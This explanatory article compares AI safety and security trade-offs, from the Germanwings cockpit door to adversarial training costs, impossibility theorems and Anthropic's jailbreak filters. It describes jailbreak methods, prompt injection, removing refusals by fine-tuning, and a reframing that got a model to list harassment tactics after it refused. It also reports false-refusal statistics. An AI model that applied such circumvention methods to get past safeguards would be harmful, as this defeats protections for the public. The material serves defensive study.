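# Safety and security in long-term AI deployment, and the trade-offs between them

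## What AI safety and AI security mean, and how they can conflict

The aim of AI safety is that an artificial intelligence system does not harm people or society and behaves in line with their values, whether or not anyone attacks it. The aim of AI security is that the system, its data and its safeguards withstand deliberate attack, theft and misuse. An organisation that runs an AI system for years has to pursue both, and a measure that serves one may help, harm or have no effect on the other. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry drew the same distinction long before AI developers did. The reinforced cockpit door is a well-documented case from aviation in which the two aims conflicted.

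### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Secretary of Transportation convened a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants to examine cockpit doors. The team judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the new danger of intruders, and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed. International standards then required the cockpit doors of large passenger aircraft to resist small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, recounts this history.

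Regulators did foresee one safety problem, that the pilots might fall unconscious behind a door nobody could open. The Airbus A320 that BEA examined had a keypad in the cabin for this situation. The normal code sounds a one-second buzzer in the cockpit, and a pilot then unlocks the door with a switch or leaves it shut. An emergency code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot who moves the switch to "lock" cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this any number of times. This override protects against a hijacker who has forced the code out of a flight attendant, but it makes the whole design depend on trusting whoever is at the controls.

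That trust was misplaced on Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. The captain left the cockpit at cruising altitude, and within half a minute the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The co-pilot was suffering from a psychiatric disorder and had told neither his employer nor an aviation doctor. The voice recorder picked up one buzz from the keypad, four calls on the cabin interphone, repeated knocking and finally violent blows on the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A 2013 crash in Namibia, which killed 33 people on an aircraft of the Mozambican airline LAM, had been a warning. The captain was alone in the cockpit while someone knocked to get in.

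Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. In practice, a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. The lock stayed the same. An EASA task force examined whether the rule might let the wrong person into the cockpit and found no reported incidents of this, although the German pilots' and flight attendants' unions suggested that airlines could drop the rule. The task force also looked at the door's manual lock, a back-up for the electronic one, and could find no suitable replacement. Pilots at ten European airlines used the manual lock about once in 250,000 flights, FlightGlobal reported.

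The French investigators did not recommend changing the cockpit door either. They argued that no system could stop threats from both inside and outside the cockpit, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). FlightGlobal reported that they considered an attack from the cabin the greater risk. Their eleven recommendations dealt mostly with pilots' mental health, doctors' duty of confidentiality and pilots' fear of losing their licences and income.

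In July 2016 EASA relaxed the two-person rule and left each airline to assess the risks and decide. On 18 May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the two-person cockpit as the preferred approach. EASA cited flights on which the pilot left alone in the cockpit had become incapacitated, and experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory. In Europe the rule remains advisory, and an airline may depart from it by demonstrating an equivalent level of safety.

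EASA also drew on *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study it had commissioned from consultants, whose views it does not necessarily share. The study rated the reinforced door's effect on safety as "high negative", but added that regulators must balance this against the door's large benefit for security. Both effects are hard to measure, especially the security benefit, because a deterred hijacking leaves no evidence like the wreckage and recordings from a crash behind a locked door.

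### What each aim protects

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming the world around it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot misleading its user. Security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Its traditional goals are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system or its data) and availability (the service keeps running for authorized users).

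*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires an asset worth attacking, an adversary and a weakness the adversary can exploit.

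Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his result differs from hers, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. The two techniques look alike, and a test with random noise would not reveal the difference.

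Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm usually gives the same answer as distinguishing them by intent, but the two can differ on misuse. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot to draft a fraudulent letter and it complies. He has not broken into the system and the victim is outside it, so the direction of harm makes this a safety failure, but his intent points towards security. Qi and colleagues treat malicious use as a problem that needs both safety and security work.

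Authors also disagree about whether one field contains the other. Qi and colleagues found that some influential research agendas count attacks on AI systems as a safety problem, some definitions from the security community make safety a part of security, and some writers treat alignment, system safety and security as separate. Official usage also varies. A US National Science Foundation funding programme for "safe" learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, and in 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), which has complicated negotiations over nuclear weapons.

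The distinction between safety and security may affect both regulation and legal liability. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean them to cover attacks without saying so, officials who learned the term in the nuclear field may write rules that leave attacks out. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of the five about attacks on AI. They also suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if it released a model with no safeguards and harm followed. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through its safeguards, the legal link between the company and the harm might be severed. They stress that this area of law is unsettled.

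Safety includes several aims. One is alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers, users and society intend. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three ideals of alignment: a model that does its tasks reliably, a model that does not worsen undesirable social trends, and a future system that does not seize control from people. These ideals can also conflict. For example, making fewer false statements makes a model more reliable, but a researcher who worries about takeover may object to any gain in competence without countermeasures. Jha and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to different threat models, which are accounts of who or what might cause harm and how.

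### Language models and their safeguards

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model may have many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers keep the weights secret, while others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight".

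Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach refusals, among other things. They collect many requests that the model should turn down and adjust its weights so that it becomes less likely to comply. A safeguard, which the press often calls a "guardrail", is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Learned refusals are one kind of safeguard. Another is a filter, a separate program that checks what users send or what the model returns and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. Both kinds sometimes block legitimate requests too, and this mistake is called a false refusal.

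A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. It can be a made-up story that disguises the request, or a string of odd characters that an attacker computes from the model's weights. Prompt injection is a related attack that plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Someone who has the weights may need neither method, since fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance can remove its refusals.

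Critics of jailbreak research argue that its standard demonstration, a request for instructions to build a bomb, produces naive answers of little practical use. Qi and colleagues grant that the danger from jailbreaks was moderate, judging by the models of 2024, but argue that the integrity of the safeguard deserves study in its own right because the harm from breaking it will grow as models become more capable. Their argument has held up well, since safeguards matter much more on a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

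### Average case and worst case

With enough data, an engineer can estimate how often an accidental fault occurs and decide whether the rate is tolerable. The estimate does not hold against an attacker, who chooses the circumstances. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times can become a certainty once an attacker controls the conditions that lead to it. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day and gives dangerous help in response to one in a million. Chance alone would produce about ten failures a day, mostly for users who had no use for the answer. A person who learns which wording causes the failure gets the dangerous answer every time and can share the wording with others.

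The difference appears in what training minimizes. Let the loss L(w, x) measure how badly a model with weights w behaves on input x. Ordinary training adjusts w to minimize the *average* loss over a fixed collection of typical inputs, while training against an attacker adjusts w to minimize the *maximum* loss over every input the attacker can send. Teaching a model to refuse a list of forbidden requests minimizes an average, however long the list is. This partly explains why trained refusals work well on plain requests and poorly on disguised ones.

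Safety and security researchers judge the same safeguard differently. In security research, a single successful attack tailored to a defence is often enough to discredit it. A safety engineer may keep that defence because it still prevents most accidental harm. Watermarks, for example, are hidden statistical marks that show that a machine produced a text. In theory, for any watermarked text there is an unmarked text with the same meaning, so an attacker who knows enough about the system can always escape detection. But most people do not try to, and the watermark still identifies their text as machine-produced. Qi and colleagues argue that lawmakers make a mistake when they write labelling rules that suit ordinary users and then expect the same rules to stop determined forgers.

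### Four ways in which the aims interact

Engineers of power plants and other industrial installations faced these problems earlier. In a 2015 survey of industrial control systems, Siwar Kriaa, Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues used four categories to describe how safety and security relate. The same categories apply to AI with little adjustment.

Safety and security can depend on each other. Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse requests from criminals, but criminals who are refused will try jailbreaks, so the safety measure works only as long as it withstands them. Lin and colleagues also describe a dependence in the opposite direction. A model that trusts its inputs too readily has a safety flaw, which attackers can exploit through prompt injection.

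Safety and security can also reinforce each other. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on a defence meant to protect image classifiers from hostile inputs. Attackers found a way round it, but it still made the classifiers noticeably more robust to common forms of image corruption. Someone judging the defence on security alone would have discarded it and lost this safety gain.

Safety and security *conflict* when progress on one sets back the other, as happened with the cockpit door. Openness about how an AI model works lets outsiders find errors and build justified trust, but Lin and colleagues warn that it may also show attackers the model's weak points. Training a model to withstand hostile inputs can also make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Such conflicts force someone to choose, and the people left worse off may have had no part in the choice.

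Finally, the aims can be *independent*. Lin and colleagues mention that a hospital's diagnostic system may protect patient records perfectly and still serve some patients badly because of bias in its training data. Better encryption would not reduce that bias. Even when the aims are independent, safety and security work still compete for the same staff and money, and people can mistake success at one for success at both.

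The same measure may fall under more than one relation between safety and security. The cockpit door is necessary for safety when a hijacker is in the cabin but a hazard when a suicidal pilot is at the controls, and its designers could not know which situation a given flight would face.

### Why years of service make the choice harder

A pre-release test evaluates a system only as it was when tested. Attackers keep adapting to defences after release, so past attacks are a weak guide to future ones. Developers also keep changing the system. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a known flaw, the developer issues a fix, and the fix introduces a new safety problem or a subtler vulnerability. Each round can change how the model treats people who never attacked it.

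Even if a model stays the same, the requests people send it drift away from the data the developer trained it on, and people's expectations of it shift. In the social sense of alignment that Jha and colleagues describe, the standard is the norms of the society that uses the model. A model with unchanged weights can therefore become misaligned because those norms have changed, and a level of refusal that seemed prudent at release may later look negligent or patronising.

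Aviation has dealt with this conflict for a quarter of a century in the case of the secure cockpit door. EASA's consultants noted that airlines adopted the door when passenger screening and ground checks were far less developed than they are now. Since then, several of the worst cases have involved people authorized to be in the cockpit, and the consultants asked whether the procedures around the door still suit today's threats. The door itself has not changed, but EASA has twice changed the advice it first gave in 2015 on who should be behind it.

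## What adversarial training costs in accuracy and fairness

Nobody can count the hijackings that the cockpit door has prevented, so its benefit is hard to weigh against its drawbacks. The trade-off is easier to measure in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". Researchers measure how often a classifier is right on ordinary pictures (its ordinary accuracy) and how often it is right after an attacker has altered them (its accuracy under attack). When a car misreads a road sign, the mistake is a safety failure if the sign is ordinary and a security failure if a vandal has altered it. Adversarial training, the best-known defence against altered pictures, makes classifiers much harder to fool, but it usually makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures, and accuracy falls far more in some categories than in others.

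### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. The alteration to a picture can be so slight that people do not notice it. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on such pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

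min over w of E [ max over a in S of L(w, x + a, y) ]

As before, w stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. Here x is a picture and y is its correct label. For each picture, the attacker picks the worst alteration a from a set S of permitted ones, and E is the average over all pictures. The model learns to resist only the alterations in S. Researchers commonly let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

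Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In one training step, the program took a photograph of a cat, for example, and shifted every colour value at random within the limit of 8. It then calculated whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moved the value by 2 in that direction. If this took a value more than 8 from the original, the program set it back to the limit. After seven rounds, the picture still looked like a cat to a person, but the model was more likely to misclassify it. The program then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Each adjustment therefore takes seven calculations that ordinary training does not need.

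Seven rounds of search may not find the worst alteration to a picture. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of the individual pictures they tested, and the searches ended at very similar losses. This suggests that attackers who use the same kind of search will not do much better, but a different kind of attack might.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a network given ordinary training labelled 95.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. Network size also mattered. Some small networks that could learn a task by ordinary training learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave every picture the same label.

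In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured how the loss of accuracy grows with the strength of the attack. They used another network, which reached 92.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training.

| Permitted change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after ordinary training |
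|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 of 255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At the largest attack size, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 13 points and raised accuracy under attack by 42 points. Training on an equal mix of ordinary and altered pictures reduced the loss by five points but also reduced the gain by four.

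Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On these figures, the adversarially trained classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 23% of the pictures it classifies. Few classifiers face so many attacks, though a mistake chosen by an attacker may do far more damage than an accidental one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs. They warned that if robustness reduces accuracy on those signs, the car's designer might be tempted to do without it.

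Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when they had only a few training pictures, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered copies worked as extra examples. As they added pictures, the improvement shrank and eventually became a loss. They also found that the pixels that most influenced an adversarially trained model lay along edges and other features that people recognise, while those that most influenced an ordinary model looked like noise.

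### A theorem about accuracy under attack

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the loss of accuracy was more than a flaw in the training method. To show that it could be unavoidable, they invented a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however it is trained.

A classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its inputs are one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of η times y and a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label.

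Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero in the correct direction. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 95% of the time. Maximizing ordinary accuracy therefore means relying on the weak features.

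An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in the example, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

The theorem extends this result to every classifier. If the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and an ordinary accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

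The 19% comes from counting the classifier's errors. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so on at least four-fifths of it, the classifier must have relied on the weak features rather than the strong one.

On 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right. After the attack, it still points to the right label on these inputs, but the weak features point to the wrong one. Each attacked input is then statistically identical to an ordinary input with the opposite label and a misleading strong feature. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five, as it does on those ordinary inputs, and gets the label wrong. It is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

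That leaves the 5% of inputs on which the strong feature was misleading from the start. After the attack, all the features of these inputs point to the wrong label, so the classifier could be right only by going against all of them. It would then also misclassify ordinary inputs whose features all point to the right label. Those mistakes would use up the 1% error it is allowed and lower its total accuracy under attack.

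The upper bound on accuracy under attack rises quickly as ordinary accuracy falls. It is 76% when ordinary accuracy is 96%, and 95% when ordinary accuracy is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures, so the bound cannot be lowered at that point. In this task, gaining the last four points of ordinary accuracy lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points.

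More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. The choice of training method still matters. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, under slightly stricter conditions, standard training gives a common type of linear classifier an accuracy above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training stops it from using the weak features and gives it an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

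Real classifiers show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The more accurate models tended to fail after smaller alterations to the images. For one type of attack, the paper's fitted curve implies that raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the size of the alteration an attacker needs. This fits the idea that accurate models pick up faint clues, but a comparison of existing models cannot show that a model that is both accurate and robust is impossible.

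### Whether real pictures fit the theorem

Yang and colleagues argued that the theorem does not apply to ordinary image recognition, because pictures of cats and ships do not overlap the way the two labels do in the invented task. In that task, an input with label +1 can look exactly like one with label −1, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a bell curve extends forever in both directions.

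Yang and colleagues tested this on four image benchmarks. They first had to remove a handful of noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, while an attacker may typically change each value by only 0.031 (8 out of 255). In the other three benchmarks too, the closest such pair was at least three times as far apart as a typical attack could move a picture.

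If classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues described one that measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r. The picture is still less than r from a cat and more than r from any picture in another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

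The proof has a practical weakness because its classifier requires every possible picture in each class, and a developer has only a sample. Two unrelated photographs also nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, even if both show cats, so the distance between classes does little to help a program learn what cats have in common. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their result leaves open how to train such a classifier.

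They still found a gap in their own experiments. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. On a selection of ImageNet photographs, where they allowed much smaller alterations, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only about three points and raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 82%.

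Yang and colleagues blamed much of the gap on poor generalization. On the CIFAR-10 pictures it had trained on, the adversarially trained network was right 99.8% of the time, and about 93% of the time under attack, but this resistance to attack did not carry over to new pictures. The researchers therefore added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of particular examples. On a benchmark of house numbers, dropout raised the accuracy of one robust training method from 91.9% to 94.1% on ordinary pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Ordinary training reached 96.7% on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped less, and robust networks stayed more than seven points behind ordinarily trained ones on ordinary pictures.

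More data might narrow the gap further. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning to resist attacks can take many more examples than learning to be accurate. Unlimited data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task they studied, but not in the one Tsipras and colleagues studied. The main dispute is over which task more closely resembles image recognition. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured supports the view that the conflict is avoidable.

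Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, current models may still get their high scores from fragile clues, and would lose accuracy if training removed them. Whether the conflict is inherent or comes from the available methods matters little to a developer who has to release a product, but it affects whether more research could remove the conflict. The measurements date from 2017 to 2020 and come from benchmark pictures, so they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a system built today.

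### Uneven losses between classes

An average can hide much larger losses in some classes than in others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the errors of ordinary and adversarially trained networks class by class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples could not explain the differences.

| Class | Error on ordinary pictures, ordinary training | Error on ordinary pictures, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
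|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Under attack, the ordinary network got every picture wrong in all four classes. Adversarial training reduced the error on cars by 66 points but the error on cats by only 17. Cats also paid more for this protection, with 23.5 extra points of error on ordinary pictures compared with 4.3 for cars. (The figures for cats vary by up to two points between different parts of the paper.)

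Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rates for both cats and cars on ordinary pictures, but the classifier now misread one cat in three and only one car in sixteen. The difference between the two classes under attack is harder to explain away, because both had a 100% error rate before the training.

Xu and colleagues offered an explanation based on two classes of points, one compact and one spread out. Even the best ordinary straight-line boundary misclassifies more of the spread-out class. A classifier that has to withstand attacks must treat each class as if it lay closer to the other. With less room between them, it makes the fewest mistakes overall by moving the boundary towards the spread-out class and misclassifying more of its points. Adversarial training therefore raises the error of the spread-out class and lowers that of the compact one, which shows that the unfairness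 need not be just a side effect of lower average accuracy. This explains only part of the CIFAR-10 results, where errors also rose for the easier classes.

To remedy this, Xu and colleagues set a limit on how far any class may fall behind the average, for example five percentage points. During training, they repeatedly checked each class and gave more weight to those over the limit. Extra weight alone did little to protect a class against attacks. With pictures of deer, it reduced the number that an attack could cause the classifier to misread, but the classifier misread more unaltered ones. Training the weaker classes against larger alterations worked better. With both changes, the worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, and its error on unaltered pictures fell from 33.8% to 26.8%. The average error on unaltered pictures rose by 1.5 points.

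*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) described the fairness of adversarially trained models as "still not satisfying" despite several proposed remedies. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning a biased robust model for just two passes through the training data made it much fairer, with little loss of average accuracy.

These experiments measured fairness between kinds of object. Xu and colleagues suggested that a face recognition system might similarly give ethnic groups different levels of protection, but they did not test this. If it did, the least protected people would be unlikely to notice, because developers usually report an average. The developer decides how much average accuracy to give up for the worst-off class, and the method of Xu and colleagues requires setting this trade-off as a number.

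### Impossibility claims about language models

The formula for adversarial training requires a set of permitted alterations. For pictures, it is workable to cap how much each colour value can change, although Yang and colleagues acknowledged that this covers only a small portion of possible attacks. Jailbreaks of language models can use any wording, so there is no obvious restriction that is equally simple. Researchers looking for general limits on language models have therefore used other arguments.

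In 2025 West and Aydin described an "alignment paradox", in which the methods developers use to align language models also give adversaries something to exploit. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* as one of several known trade-offs. The paradox assumes an adversary who can act on what the model learned in alignment training, through prompts or by altering the model. This access varies between deployed systems. Anyone can prompt a public chatbot, but only people who have the weights can alter them directly. The paradox also doesn't imply that an unaligned model would be safer, since such a model might help the adversary without being tricked.

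Mattsson and colleagues' own result concerns advice that can help both an attacker and a defender. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, for things to say to a coworker to make her unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that they feared a coworker might do this to them, it listed likely tactics with sample wording. A user with bad intentions could get the same list by phrasing the request the second way.

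Perhaps a clever enough AI could find advice that helps only the well-meaning user. To test this idea, Mattsson and colleagues modelled the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The AI has that power and offers advice. They proved that the following three conditions cannot all hold:

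- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
- The AI gives both sides the same advice, because it cannot tell them apart.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. He reads the same advice and works out the defender's best strategy just as she does. In almost all games of this type, he can then find his own best strategy by solving a system of linear equations. The result matters only if finding a best strategy from scratch is harder than solving such equations, because otherwise the attacker would not need the advice. Computer scientists believe that it is harder but have not proved it.

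The first condition requires full help in every game, so the theorem does not cover an AI that gives slightly imperfect advice or fails to help in a few games. The theorem therefore does not show that every useful answer helps an attacker equally.

Other examples in the paper show that the defender's gain depends on what the AI shares and with whom. In one, two players search for a treasure in one of two places. If both choose the right place or both choose the wrong one, they split it. Without advice, each can expect half. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three-quarters, but if it tells both players, each can again expect only half. In another game, some facts help only the defender and others only the attacker. The AI can raise the defender's expected payoff from a half to three-quarters by publishing only the facts that help her.

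An AI that means well can even make the defender worse off. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker cannot tell which. He chooses a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. Now add an AI that can publicly prove that a defender is strong. It will do so whenever it can, because the attacker then leaves her alone and her payoff rises to 3. But the attacker can now infer from the AI's silence that a defender is weak, so he launches a major attack and her payoff is −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this only by committing in advance to stay silent about every defender. This result does not require the two sides' interests to be completely opposed.

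Deployed systems only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. No real AI has unlimited computing power, and most conversations are not zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. Mattsson and colleagues chose such games because "helpful" and "harmful" can be defined in them precisely enough for a proof. The assumption that the AI cannot tell the two sides apart is more realistic for a public chatbot that answers an anonymous user's single question. The assumption does not hold where a developer screens users first, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some of their most capable models.

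To tell attackers from defenders, a chatbot could also ask follow-up questions or consider a user's earlier conversations. But an attacker can invent a story, or behave well for several rounds until he gets the advice he wants. How well these methods work depends on what the chatbot can check and how much effort the deception takes. Collecting more personal information for such checks also reduces honest users' privacy.

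## How jailbreak filters affect ordinary users

A chatbot that answers anonymous users has little information about them beyond the text of the conversation, so the filters around the most capable models block some legitimate requests along with the jailbreaks. Anthropic has published figures on both for its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters it introduced in 2025 and redesigned in 2026.

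### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a filter designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. An untrained person would need correct help with many steps in a row, so a method that unlocks only one answer is of limited use to them.

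The work starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the filter should block and what it should let through. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list is much longer and covers common medicines, the chemistry of baking and school laboratory work. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this filter is meant to block only help with chemical weapons.

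The researchers then turned the list into training data. A version of Claude with no training in refusing wrote requests on every topic on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second program removed examples in which the model had refused anyway. Other programs translated and reworded the rest and combined them with known jailbreaks. The researchers also added harmless conversations from outside contractors. They then fine-tuned two language models on the labelled examples, one to check requests and one to check answers.

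The input filter scores a request before the main model replies. The output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. After each fragment, the filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user may already have read something dangerous by then. In a check of 10,000 attempted attacks, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

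The filter's thresholds determine how often it wrongly refuses ordinary users, and the developer decides in advance how many of these refusals are acceptable. Sharma and colleagues first limited the increase in false refusals, for example to half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

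### What the tests measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype jailbreak filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot site, which would have made it useless as a product.

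The low refusal rate usually associated with the method comes from a later version, whose constitution was different and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own trained refusals. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The 405 testers never attacked this version, so no system in the paper had both the long human test and the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty programme for the first generation.

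*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which judges an answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. Checking everything this way with a large filter took 50% more computing than the old design, so the researchers first screen traffic with a probe, a simple formula that needs little computing because it uses numbers the main model already produces while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large filter, and the two scores together determine whether to block it. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 fragments of text so that one alarming word would not be enough to flag a whole conversation.

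| System | Refusals on real traffic | Results against attacks | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | about 44% of traffic | no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | high, no figure given |
| Later version (2025) | 0.38 points more than without filters | over 95% of automated attacks blocked | 23.7% |
| Successor (2026) | 0.05% of traffic | one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | about 1% |

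The table has no block rate for the successor because Cunningham and colleagues measured its strength differently. They counted how often human attackers found a method that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 0.005 such methods per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the older design.

Anthropic's summary describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic as an 87% drop. Most of that drop probably has little to do with the new architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with their own settings, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new design refuses about a third less than that. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every refused query, including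 any real attacks. The rate of false refusals on that traffic is therefore at most 0.05%.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When attacks are rare, even a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.5% of legitimate requests can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 950 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 84% of its blocks are mistakes.

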